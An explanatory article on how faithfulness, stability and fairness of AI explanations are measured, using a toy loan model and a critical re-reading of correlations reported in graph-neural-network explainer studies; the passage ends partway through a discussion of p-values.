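# Faithfulness, stability and fairness of AI explanations: whether they trade off, and what correlations across methods show

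## What do faithfulness, stability and fairness of an explanation mean, and how are they measured?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the predictions of complex models understandable to people. A deep neural network or a large collection of decision trees computes its output in more steps than anyone can follow, so researchers have built separate methods, called *explainers*, that take a trained model and one input and return an explanation of the prediction. Explanations matter in lending, for example, because a creditor in the United States who turns down an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) recount in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that developers have proposed using explainers to produce those reasons when a black-box model made the decision.

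An explanation can be wrong, but there is usually no known correct explanation to check it against, so researchers score explainers on properties they can compute. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model does. *Stability* is how little the explanation changes when something that should not matter changes. *Fairness* concerns how explanations deal with social groups, and it has two quite different meanings. Whether a method that does well on one of these properties tends to do well or badly on the others depends heavily on what researchers measure.

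In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed mathematical definitions of explanation properties and found that researchers use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. They sorted nearly all of the definitions into four families: robustness (here, stability); fidelity (here, faithfulness); compactness, or how much effort an explanation takes to read; and homogeneity, or whether a property such as fidelity holds equally across groups.

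### One loan model, several explainers

Take a toy model that estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. It uses three features, income, savings and debt, on a scale where 0 is a low reference value and 1 is high:

$$f = 0.3 + 0.3\cdot\text{income} + 0.1\cdot\text{savings} - 0.2\cdot\text{debt} + 0.2\cdot\text{income}\cdot\text{savings}$$

The last term makes savings count for more when income is high. The bank approves anyone who scores above 0.5. An applicant with a 1 on all three features scores 0.7 and gets the loan, while one with a 0 on all three scores 0.3. An explanation should show why the first applicant scored 0.7.

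One kind of explanation is an *attribution*, which gives each feature a number for its influence on the prediction. Explainers compute these numbers in different ways.

Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as each feature changes. The slopes for this applicant are 0.5 for income, 0.3 for savings and −0.2 for debt. Integrated Gradients refines this by averaging each feature's slope along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplying the average by the change in that feature. If the reference input is three zeros, the slope for income rises from 0.3 to 0.5 along the line and averages 0.4. The slope for savings averages 0.2, and the slope for debt stays at −0.2. The results add up to 0.4, which is exactly the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score of 0.3. This property is called completeness.

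Perturbation methods alter or remove features and measure how the output changes. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each feature's contribution across the orders. Income adds 0.3 when it enters before savings and 0.5 when it enters after, so its SHAP value is 0.4. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree here only because the formula is simple.

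Surrogate methods fit a small readable model to the big one in the neighbourhood of the input. LIME generates altered copies of the applicant, collects the model's score for each, and fits a linear model that gives nearer copies more weight. Its coefficients are the attribution. With copies very close to the applicant they would land near the plain slopes. (Authors draw these class boundaries differently, and some file LIME under perturbation methods because it perturbs inputs on the way to its surrogate.)

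Income's influence is therefore 0.5 or 0.4, depending on the explainer. Both values are valid because the slope describes the effect of a small change in income now, while the average describes income's share of the whole distance from the reference applicant.

Other explainers return a *mask*, which marks each feature as important (1) or not (0). Masks are common for graph neural networks, which take data made of nodes joined by edges. These masks may mark edges as well as features. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) apply a mask by setting everything marked 0 to zero, then running the model on what remains. Any attribution can be turned into a mask by choosing how many of the top features to keep. If the bank keeps only the top feature, the applicant's mask is 1 for income and 0 for savings and debt.

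### Faithfulness

The most direct check on a list of important features is to take them away. If the explanation picked well, the score should collapse. The reverse check keeps only those features, and the score should survive. Research on language calls the two measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without its top } k \text{ features})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x \text{ with only its top } k \text{ features})$$

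An explanation counts as faithful if its comprehensiveness is high and its sufficiency is low. For an explanation that ranks income first, setting income to 0 lowers the applicant's score from 0.7 to 0.2, a comprehensiveness of 0.5. Keeping income and setting the other two features to 0 gives a score of 0.6, a sufficiency of 0.1. An explanation that ranked debt first would do very badly on both measures. Removing debt raises the score to 0.9, a comprehensiveness of −0.2, and keeping only debt lowers it to 0.1, a sufficiency of 0.6.

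Subhash and colleagues describe comprehensiveness as a guard against false positives, features that the explanation lists but the model barely uses, and sufficiency as a guard against false negatives, features that the explanation leaves out but the model needs. Both checks also apply to language models, with words or word pieces in place of income and debt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses them this way, with the logarithm of the answer's probability as the score, and averages over several values of *k* to avoid arbitrarily choosing how many pieces to mask.

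The value used to replace a "removed" feature is a second arbitrary choice, and its effect is harder to average away. In the loan model, an income of zero represents a poor applicant. If the bank had used the average income instead, the score would have fallen less and income would have looked less important. Some replacements also create inputs unlike any in the training data, and nobody knows how the model's behaviour on those inputs relates to its behaviour on real applicants.

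Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the order of the features. An explainer that gave income 0.4 and one that gave it 40 would come out the same. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, tests the numbers themselves. It treats the attribution as a forecast. Change the input by some amount $I$, let the attribution $\phi$ predict how far the output will fall, and compare the prediction with the actual fall:

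$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_I$ means an average over the changes the evaluator chooses to try. A lower score is better. Suppose the bank tries four equally likely changes to the applicant's data: setting income to 0, savings to 0, debt to 0, or all three to 0 at once.

| Set to 0 | Actual fall | Integrated Gradients predicts | Squared error | Plain gradient predicts | Squared error |
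|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Savings | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Debt | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| All three | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| **Average** | | | **0.005** | | **0.01** |

Integrated Gradients wins, with half the infidelity of the plain gradient. Now delete the row in which all three features go to zero. The plain gradient scores a perfect 0 and Integrated Gradients scores about 0.007, so the order flips. This is no quirk of the toy model. Yeh and colleagues proved that for tiny changes to single features the gradient is the best possible explanation, and that for a single jump to a fixed reference input the best explanations are those that satisfy completeness, as Integrated Gradients does. An infidelity score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which changes went into it. (The comparison above is legitimate only because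 every feature of this applicant sits exactly 1 away from its reference value. Slopes and contributions are otherwise on different scales, and Yeh and colleagues advise against comparing them directly.)

There are many other metrics, and they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), an open-source benchmark for explainers on tabular data, includes eleven metrics, eight of which measure faithfulness. Six of those eight need a ground truth, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression, which can be read directly from the model. Four of the six measure the share of top features that the explanation identifies correctly, the share it also puts in the right position, the share it also gives the right sign, and the share for which it gets both position and sign right. The other two measure the correlation between the explanation's ranking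 of features and the true ranking, and the share of feature pairs that the explanation puts in the right order.

An explanation can be faithful to a model but disagree with the ground truth about the data. For example, if income alone determines who repays a loan but closely tracks postcode, an accurate model may rely on postcode. A faithful explanation would then identify postcode, which doesn't match the ground truth. OpenXAI's synthetic data have independent features for this reason.

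The benchmark's other two faithfulness metrics can be computed without knowing the correct explanation. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds a little random noise to the top features and averages the absolute change in the predicted probability, so higher is better. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) adds the noise to all the other features, so lower is better. These metrics resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but they change features slightly instead of deleting them. For masks on graphs, Agarwal and colleagues compute an *unfaithfulness* score. They make slightly altered copies of a node, run the model on each copy with and without the mask, and average the distance between the two predictions. This score is close to sufficiency, except that it tests one mask on a whole neighbourhood of inputs.

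### Stability

Two applicants who are nearly identical should get nearly identical explanations, or at least neither would have much reason to believe theirs if they did not. The usual measure follows from that. Add a little noise to the input, explain the noisy copy, and take the distance between the two explanations. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, write it as

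$$\text{instability} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert E(x) - E(\tilde{x}) \rVert_1\big]$$

where $E(x)$ is the attribution for input $x$, $\tilde{x}$ is the noisy copy, and the double bars add up the absolute differences feature by feature. Yeh and colleagues take the largest distance within a fixed radius instead of the average, which suits someone worried about manipulation. One freak neighbour can then determine the whole score.

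When the loan applicant's savings fall from 1 to 0.9, the Integrated Gradients attributions change from 0.40, 0.20 and −0.20 to 0.39, 0.18 and −0.20, a distance of 0.03. Whether that is large depends on the size of the attributions and of the change in the input, so OpenXAI uses relative measures. Its relative input stability divides the proportional change in the explanation by the proportional change in the input and takes the largest ratio among neighbours with the same predicted class. Despite the name, lower values mean more stable explanations. For this one neighbour, again measuring distance as the sum of absolute differences, the explanation changed by 3.75% and the input by 3.33%, a ratio of about 1.1. The benchmark's two other stability metrics divide instead by the change in the model's internal representation or in its output probabilities.

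Some of that movement is correct, because the applicant's score fell from 0.70 to 0.67 and attributions that add up to the score must change with it. The ideal instability is therefore not zero. An explainer that returned the same three numbers for every applicant would be perfectly stable but, as Yeh and colleagues point out, uninformative.

So far, "something that should not matter" has meant a small change in the input. People also use "stability" for two other situations, and the three should be kept separate.

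LIME draws its altered copies at random, so running it twice on the same applicant with different random seeds can give two different attributions. Dai and colleagues call this inconsistency and measure it as the average distance between one run and several others. The applicant and the model are fixed, so any difference comes from the explainer. A plain gradient involves no randomness, so its inconsistency is zero. A related property is sensitivity to the explainer's settings, such as the number of samples or the choice of reference input.

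*Retraining the model.* The bank retrains its model, on newer data or just from another random starting point, and the applicant's explanation changes. This may be bad news for an applicant who was following last month's advice, but it doesn't show that the explanation method is at fault. If the new model relies on savings where the old one relied on income, a faithful explanation has to change. In some tests, the explanation is supposed to change. Subhash and colleagues describe one that replaces a model's trained weights with random ones. An explanation that looks the same afterwards cannot have depended much on what the model had learned.

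OpenXAI and the graph study both measure stability under small input changes. Their scores don't show how an explainer behaves across seeds or retrained models.

### Fairness, in two senses

People who call an explanation fair may mean that the explainer works equally well for everyone, or that the explanation accurately shows how fair the *model* is. Dai and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two meanings, and much confusion arises when papers and readers do not.

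Equal quality is the easier one to write down. Pick any metric $M$ of faithfulness or stability, average it over the people in each group, and subtract:

$$\text{quality gap} = \left|\frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{x\in D_0} M(x) - \frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{x\in D_1} M(x)\right|$$

$D_0$ and $D_1$ are the two groups, say men and women among the bank's applicants. If average infidelity is 0.005 for men and 0.012 for women, the quality gap is 0.007, and a significance test can help determine whether such a small difference is more than chance. A woman who is wrongly told she was rejected because of her debt may pay it off and be rejected again, because the model's decision depended on her income, while a man in the same position gets advice that works. OpenXAI measures fairness this way, comparing subgroup averages of its other metrics. With more than two groups, evaluators can report the largest shortfall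 of any group from the overall average, or the mean difference over all pairs of groups.

A gap in explanation quality between groups doesn't show how good the explanations are. An explainer that gave equally useless explanations for men and women would have a gap of zero.

*Fairness preservation* is whether an explanation shows the bias, or lack of bias, that the model has. In *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) argued that explanations should not make a fair model look biased or an unfair model look innocuous. They proposed one version of this requirement for individuals and another for groups, and the graph study quantified both.

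The individual version flips a person's sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, and leaves everything else alone. The explanation should change to the extent that the model's output changes:

$$E(x) - E(x^{s}) \approx f(x) - f(x^{s})$$

Here $x^{s}$ is the same person with the attribute flipped. Agarwal and colleagues adopt nearly the same definition, with the distance between the explanations proportional to the difference between the predictions. What they compute in their experiments is shorter:

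$$\text{counterfactual fairness mismatch} = D\big(E(x), E(x^{s})\big)$$

where $D$ is a normalised sum of absolute differences. The model's side of the comparison has dropped out, and that has consequences. Suppose the bank's model subtracts 0.2 from the score of everyone in group 1. Flip an applicant from group 0 to group 1, and Integrated Gradients moves the attribution for group membership from 0 to −0.2. That is the right thing for it to do, since the model discriminates and the explanation shows it. The metric still records the movement as an error. An explainer that gave group membership no weight at all, and so covered up the discrimination, could get a perfect 0. For a model with no such bias the metric does work as a false-alarm detector. For a biased one, a low value can mean that the explainer missed the bias.

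The group version starts from statistical parity, the requirement that a favourable decision be equally likely in both groups. The parity gap is the amount by which a set of decisions misses it:

$$SP = \big|\Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0) - \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1)\big|$$

with $\hat{y}=1$ for an approval and $s$ for the sensitive attribute. Compute the gap once from the model's ordinary predictions and once from its predictions when it receives only the features that the explanation keeps, and take the difference:

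$$\text{group fairness mismatch} = \big|SP_{\text{model}} - SP_{\text{explanation}}\big|$$

Suppose the model approves 6 in 10 people in one group and 4 in 10 in the other, a parity gap of 0.2. When it uses only the features the explanation keeps, it approves 5 in 10 in both groups, a gap of 0. The mismatch between the two gaps is 0.2, and anyone who judged the model by the explanation would miss the bias.

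In the graph study, the decisions come from slightly altered copies of a single node, so the parity gap describes the model's behaviour around one individual, not across the bank's customers. $SP$ is also an absolute value, so it does not show the direction of the bias. If the model favours men by 0.2 and the kept features make it favour women by 0.2, the mismatch is zero.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses another definition of fairness, which requires that explanations not depend on the protected attribute once the task-relevant features are held fixed. In its example, two loan applicants differ only in their group and both are approved, but the model penalises one of them more heavily for debt. This is in effect a requirement on the model's reasoning, with explanations used to detect violations. It can conflict directly with fairness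 preservation, because a truthful explanation of a model that treats the groups differently has to differ between the groups.

### Ranking explainers on two properties at once

Once every explainer has a score on two properties, the natural next step is to ask whether the two scores move together. Spearman's rank correlation, written rho (ρ), answers this by comparing orderings. Rank the explainers on each metric, take the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each explainer, and compute

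$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of explainers. The result runs from −1, when one ordering is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. This form of the formula assumes no ties. Here are five invented explainers:

| Explainer | Unfaithfulness | Rank | Instability | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.05 | 2 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |
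| C | 0.09 | 3 | 0.15 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.20 | 4 | 0.40 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 0.30 | 5 | 0.22 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8.

Both columns measure error, so higher is worse, and a positive rho means that the more faithful explainers here are mostly also the more stable ones. If we replaced unfaithfulness with a metric on which higher is better, such as PGI, and the five explainers still ranked the same from best to worst, rho would be −0.8. A reader who skips the column headings could mistake that for evidence that faithfulness and stability conflict.

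Rho also depends only on rank order, not on the distances between scores, so it would be the same if explainer D's instability were 4.0 instead of 0.40. The same statistic is also used in this literature to measure the faithfulness of a single explanation. OpenXAI's rank correlation metric compares the explanation's ordering of *features* with the ground truth's, whereas the calculation above compares two orderings of *explainers*.

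Two properties trade off if, past some limit, an explainer can improve on one only by getting worse on the other. A correlation describes only the explainers that were compared, and all five in the table could be far short of that limit. A rho of 0.8 among them would therefore be compatible with a hard trade-off between faithfulness and stability for the best possible explainer.

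## What did the study that correlated all three properties find?

In *Probing GNN Explainers* (AISTATS 2022), the graph study behind several of the metrics above, Agarwal and colleagues scored one set of explainers on faithfulness, stability and fairness preservation and correlated the scores. Faithfulness correlated strongly with preserving group fairness, and more stable explainers strongly tended to produce explanations that changed less when a person's sensitive attribute flipped. Much of the strength of these two correlations comes from how the metrics work, though, and faithfulness and stability were almost uncorrelated.

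### The explainers, the data and the scores

A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions from data about connected things, such as the atoms in a molecule or the customers of a bank. Each thing is a node with features, and each connection is an edge. For every node, the first layer of the network combines the neighbours' features (by averaging, say) and mixes the result with the node's own. The next layer does the same with the updated values. After three layers, a node's representation contains information from nodes up to three steps away, and a classifier turns that representation into a prediction.

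In a one-layer toy example, a bank scores a client, Ana, who has edges to two similar clients, Ben and Carla. The model averages each client's income and savings, then adds 60% of Ana's own average to 40% of her neighbours' mean. Ana has 0.8 on both features, Ben has 0.9 on both and Carla has 0.7 on both, so Ana's score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.8. An explanation of that score could identify features (such as income), nodes (such as Ben) or edges (such as the link to Ben) as important.

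Agarwal and colleagues tested seven explainers, which differ in what they mark:

| Explainer | How it works | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| VanillaGrad | Takes the plain gradient of the output | Features |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients along a line from a reference input | Features |
| GraphLIME | Fits a small readable model to a node and its neighbours, as LIME does for tables | Features |
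| PGMExplainer | Alters nodes at random, records when the prediction changes, and fits a probabilistic model to the records | Nodes |
| GNNExplainer | Searches, one prediction at a time, for a small set of edges and features that preserves it | Edges and features |
| PGExplainer | Trains a separate network to pick out important edges, then applies it to every input | Edges |
| GraphMASK | Trains a small network to find edges that each layer can ignore | Edges |

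The study included two random baselines. One assigns a random importance to every node feature, and the other picks at random among a node's edges. Neither uses the model, so an explainer that works should beat both.

Only three of the study's nine datasets have a sensitive attribute, so only those three could supply all four scores. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023) describe these three in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* as part of GraphXAI, a later benchmark library. The German credit graph has 1,000 clients of a German bank, with edges between clients whose credit accounts are similar, and the model classifies clients as good or bad credit risks. The recidivism graph has 18,876 defendants from US state courts, with edges based on criminal records and demographics, and the model predicts bail decisions. The credit defaulter graph has 30,000 people, with edges based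 on how they spend and pay, and the model predicts who will miss a credit card payment.

The study tested nine methods on three datasets, which gives 27 rows of results. Each row has four scores: unfaithfulness, instability, counterfactual fairness mismatch and group fairness mismatch. All four measure error, so a positive correlation between two of them means that rows with good scores on one tend to have good scores on the other.

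Agarwal and colleagues also proved upper bounds on these errors for popular explainers. Suppose a model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. If a mask deletes features of total size $r$, the prediction can move by at most $L \times r$, which limits the mask's unfaithfulness. These bounds can be very high, since $L$ is 8 if each of three layers can double a change. An explainer with a bound of 5 may score 0.1 in practice while one with a bound of 2 scores 0.3, so explainers have to be ranked by experiment rather than by their bounds.

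### Six correlations

Agarwal and colleagues report Pearson and Spearman correlations of 0.87 between unfaithfulness and group fairness mismatch. For instability and counterfactual fairness mismatch, the Pearson correlation is 0.85 and the Spearman correlation is 0.86. Pearson's correlation, unlike Spearman's, uses the scores themselves and measures how closely they follow a straight line. The two nearly agree, so a few extreme scores probably don't explain the result.

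The four metrics form six pairs, but the paper gives correlations for only two. The other four correlations below are new calculations from the 27 rows of the paper's results.

| Pair of metrics | Spearman's rho | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness and group fairness mismatch | 0.87 | Paper |
| Instability and counterfactual fairness mismatch | 0.86 | Paper |
| Unfaithfulness and instability | −0.16 | New calculation |
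| Unfaithfulness and counterfactual fairness mismatch | −0.01 | New calculation |
| Instability and group fairness mismatch | −0.15 | New calculation |
| Counterfactual and group fairness mismatch | 0.04 | New calculation |

There are two tight pairs and nothing between them. Someone who knew only that one explainer had beaten another on faithfulness could make a good guess about group mismatch and would have to toss a coin about stability. (These values pool rows from three quite different datasets, so the second decimal place deserves little trust.)

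The last row shows that the two fairness metrics are unrelated, which I expect a casual reader of the paper to get wrong.

In this study, more faithful explainers were fairer when fairness was measured by group mismatch, but not when it was measured by counterfactual mismatch. Faithfulness and stability each correlated with fairness, but with different measures of it, so these correlations don't imply that faithfulness correlates with stability.

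A correlation of −0.16 is also far too weak to suggest that faithfulness and stability conflict. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) optimised graph explanations for several properties together. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, the resulting explanations were more stable than those of a leading baseline and had higher fidelity at every explanation size tested. Existing explainers evidently left room to improve on both.

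Popoola and Sheppard, who in 2026 still described the fairness of graph explanations as understudied, cite a 2021 finding that fairer graph models tend to get more stable explanations across demographic groups. That positive correlation is across models, whereas the correlations in the table above are across explainers.

### Random edges are hard to beat

No explainer scored best on every metric. Random edges often had the best faithfulness score, and some popular explainers, including gradient methods, did no better than a random baseline.

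Ana's score is an example of how this could happen. Deleting her edge to Ben lowers her neighbours' mean from 0.8 to 0.7, and so lowers her score from 0.8 to 0.76. Deleting her edge to Carla instead raises her score to 0.84. The error is 0.04 in both cases, so choosing an edge at random works as well as using any explainer. A mask that keeps only one of the two features halves everyone's average, which lowers Ana's score to 0.4. Even the best one-feature mask then has ten times the error of a random edge mask. The credit and bail graphs connect people who resemble each other, so their edges may be similarly interchangeable, though the scores alone cannot confirm this.

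GraphXAI has the same effect in reverse. On its main synthetic graph, a node's class depends on patterns of edges, and a feature mask leaves every edge in place. Random feature masks there have an unfaithfulness of 0.016, compared with 0.254 for the best node masks and 0.171 for the best edge masks. The best feature explainer improves on random by only 0.001. A ranking of all these masks together would mostly reflect whether they mark features, nodes or edges.

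Comparing each explainer with random masks of the same kind and size removes that problem and gives mixed results. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) compares methods that each keep the same share of the edges, using fidelity metrics, the graph counterparts of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Most explainers scored better than random edges, although DeepLIFT scored worse on two synthetic datasets. The survey treats this as evidence that the fidelity metrics are correct. But a random baseline tests the explainer and the metric together. If random edges score better, either the explainers or the metric could be poor, and a better score for the explainers does not by itself prove the metric right.

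*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) covers networks that produce an explanation with each prediction, and compares those explanations with random subgraphs of equal size. The explanations were often more faithful than the subgraphs, especially on MUTAG, but in many cases they were no better or were worse. GISST did best of all the networks on a synthetic dataset, but its unfaithfulness was still 45% worse than random.

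In GraphXAI's tests on MUTAG, five of eight explainers were less faithful than random nodes, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. Integrated Gradients was the most faithful explainer on all three molecular datasets, but it was the least faithful on the main synthetic graph with one of the two networks tested, where it scored below random nodes.

A mask that marks every feature and edge as important gets a perfect score on all four metrics. The masked input is identical to the original, so unfaithfulness and group mismatch are zero. The mask never changes, so instability and counterfactual mismatch are zero too. But this explanation is useless because it doesn't show which features or edges matter more than others. The metrics are only informative when something limits the size of the mask, and GraphXAI does this by keeping the top 25% of nodes, features or edges.

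### Two metrics that compare the same predictions

Unfaithfulness and group fairness mismatch are both measured by running the model twice, once on the full input and once on what the mask keeps. Unfaithfulness is how much the two sets of predictions differ, and group fairness mismatch is how much their parity gaps differ. If masking changes none of the predictions, both are zero.

A short proof makes the connection more exact. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of positive decisions in groups 0 and 1 when the model sees everything, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ the shares when it sees only what the mask keeps. Then

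$$\big|\,|p_0-p_1|-|q_0-q_1|\,\big| \;\le\; \big|(p_0-p_1)-(q_0-q_1)\big|$$

$$=\; \big|(p_0-q_0)-(p_1-q_1)\big| \;\le\; |p_0-q_0|+|p_1-q_1|$$

The left-hand side is the group mismatch. Both inequalities are forms of the triangle inequality, and the step between them only regroups the terms. So the group mismatch cannot exceed the change in group 0's positive rate plus the change in group 1's. If masking changes one rate by 0.03 and the other by 0.02, the mismatch is at most 0.05.

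Agarwal and colleagues state a bound of this kind as their Theorem 8, but their proof has a gap because it treats two upper bounds on the same quantity as equal, which they need not be. The bound still holds, because the two lines above derive it directly.

The bound works in only one direction, because an explanation can preserve the size of the bias while badly misrepresenting the model. Suppose the model approves 70% of one group and 50% of the other, but with the masked input it approves 40% and 20%. The parity gap is 0.2 both times, so the group mismatch is zero, yet at least 30% of the people in each group got a different decision.

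Unfaithfulness also differs from a change in positive rates. With a cut-off of 0.5, a score that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the decision but adds almost nothing to unfaithfulness, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 adds a lot and changes no decision. The correlation of 0.87 is therefore not mathematically guaranteed. An explainer with no unfaithfulness must have no group mismatch, but an unfaithful one can have a large or small mismatch, depending on the data.

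### Two metrics that compare explanations

Instability and counterfactual fairness mismatch are even more similar. Both measure the distance between the explanation of an input and the explanation of an altered copy. They differ only in how the copy is altered, which is by adding a little noise for instability and by flipping the sensitive attribute for counterfactual fairness mismatch.

An explainer that uses a lot of randomness will therefore do badly on both measures, since its explanation changes from run to run, while one that hardly responds to any change in the input will do well on both. The correlation is still not guaranteed, because an explainer could ignore a little noise but respond to a flip from 0 to 1, which is a much bigger change. In practice, the two measures ranked the explainers similarly.

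The extreme case is the constant explanation that Yeh and colleagues warned about, which is the same for every input. It is perfectly stable and has no counterfactual mismatch, even if the model directly uses the sensitive attribute.

Go back to the bank whose model subtracts 0.2 from the score of everyone in group 1. Integrated Gradients reports this penalty when an applicant's group flips, while a constant explanation never does. The definition that Agarwal and colleagues adopt, unlike the distance that they measure, takes the change in prediction into account. With a proportionality constant of 1, and leaving out the normalisation of the distance, the two come apart:

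| Explainer | Change in prediction | Change in explanation | Error under the definition | Error as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant explanation | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The order reverses, so the correlation of 0.86 shows only that explanations which change little under noise also change little when the sensitive attribute flips. It does not show that stable explainers are better at revealing whether a model treats people fairly. To say more, one would need to know how much the predictions changed. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) offers one way to exclude explanations that stay constant whatever the model does. Its impossibility results apply only to explanations that satisfy a condition of local faithfulness, which constant explanations fail.

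### GraphXAI and graphs with a known answer

The 2023 follow-up provides different data for checking both strongly correlated pairs. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues built a generator, ShapeGGen, that places small patterns in a large artificial graph. In the main version, the patterns are house-shaped, and a node's class depends on whether its immediate neighbourhood touches one house or two. The nodes of those houses are the ground-truth explanation.

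Their eight explainers include four from the table of explainers above that also appear here (Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer, PGMExplainer and PGExplainer) and the plain gradient. GradCAM and guided backpropagation are variants of gradient methods, and SubgraphX searches for an important connected piece of the graph. These are the scores for node masks on the main graph, with lower values better throughout:

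| Explainer | Unfaithfulness | Instability | Counterfactual mismatch | Group mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 0.579 | 0.920 | 0.763 | 0.023 |
| Plain gradient | 0.392 | 0.806 | 0.159 | 0.039 |
| GradCAM | 0.452 | 0.263 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.557 | 0.432 | 0.067 | 0.021 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.545 | 0.727 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.431 | 0.233 | 0.027 |
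| PGMExplainer | 0.541 | 0.984 | 0.791 | 0.096 |
| PGExplainer | 0.557 | 0.217 | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| SubgraphX | 0.254 | 0.745 | 0.241 | 0.035 |

The researchers did not correlate these columns, but doing so gives a Spearman correlation of 0.87 between instability and counterfactual mismatch, almost the same as in the earlier study. The correlation is 0.85 for a second type of graph network tested on the same data. Unfaithfulness and instability are again unrelated, with correlations of −0.04 and −0.02 for the two networks.

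The other close relationship, between unfaithfulness and group mismatch, does not hold. Their correlation is −0.32 for the first network and −0.82 for the second. SubgraphX is the most faithful explainer on both networks, but it has the worst group mismatch on the second, 0.114. Integrated Gradients is the least faithful on the second network and has the best group mismatch, 0.011.

This is consistent with the bound, because unfaithfulness is well above zero for every method here and the bound therefore permits a wide range of results. The reversal probably occurs because the protected attribute in this graph is unrelated to a node's class, and the model's parity gap is probably close to zero before any mask is applied. A mask that ruins the predictions can easily preserve a gap of zero. For example, if it makes the model put every node in the same class, both groups have the same positive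 rate. Random nodes have a group mismatch of 0.023, better than five of the eight real explainers. The 0.87 in the earlier study therefore seems specific to its datasets and explainers, whereas both studies found the link between the two distance metrics.

(One oddity concerns the distances. GraphXAI defines instability as a cosine distance between masks of zeros and ones, which cannot exceed 1. Random nodes nevertheless score 1.55 on the second network, so at least that figure must come from something other than the stated formula.)

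GraphXAI also tests fairness preservation more directly. The generator first gives each node a protected attribute equal to its class, then flips the attribute with a chosen probability. At a probability of 0.5, the attribute is unrelated to the class. The researchers call this graph "weakly unfair", although by their own description it is completely fair. At 0.75, the attribute is the opposite of the class for about three quarters of the nodes, and they call this graph "strongly unfair". Flipping a node's attribute should change explanations only on the second graph, so a low counterfactual mismatch is good on the first graph but bad on the second.

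Agarwal, Queen and colleagues report that most explainers' explanations changed on the fair graph, where they should not have, and stayed much the same on the unfair graph, where they should have changed. The figure's caption contradicts the second finding by describing the explanations on the unfair graph as sensitive to the flip. The failure on the fair graph also looks milder in the table above than in the paper's text, because seven of the eight explainers have a mismatch of 0.241 or less, compared with 0.763 for random nodes.

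Calling the result on the unfair graph a failure also assumes that the network uses the protected attribute. The generator puts a correlation into the data, but a network can learn to count houses and ignore the protected attribute. For such a network, an explanation that stays the same after the flip is correct. The fairness results do not include how far the network's predictions moved, so they cannot distinguish an explainer that missed a bias from a model that had none. The comparison also presumably used node masks, since only those are available for all eight explainers. A node mask can mark a neighbour as important but cannot mark the neighbour's protected attribute.

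The best explainers on each graph fit the correlations. GradCAM and PGExplainer, the two most stable explainers in the table, did best on the fair graph, where explanations should not change. PGMExplainer, the least stable, did best on the unfair graph, where explanations should change. But its explanations change about as much as random ones even on the fair graph, where the attribute is unrelated to the class, so it may have done well on the unfair graph simply because its explanations always change. A better test would measure how much more each explainer's explanations change when flipping the attribute changes the model's prediction than when it does not.

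## How should a correlation across explainers be read?

Agarwal and colleagues report a p-value of 2.67 × 10⁻⁹ for the rank correlation of 0.87 between unfaithfulness and group fairness mismatch. A p-value is the probability that two unrelated scores would correlate at least this strongly by chance, here about 1 in 375 million. The calculation treats the 27 rows of results as independent observations, but they come from nine explainers, each scored on the same three datasets, and an explainer that does badly on one dataset tends to do badly on the others.

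### Counting the observations

The usual calculation turns rho into a t statistic, where $n$ is the number of observations:

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

With ρ = 0.87 and n = 27, t is 8.8 and p is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, which matches the reported value apart from rounding. With n = 9, t is 4.7 and p is about 0.002.

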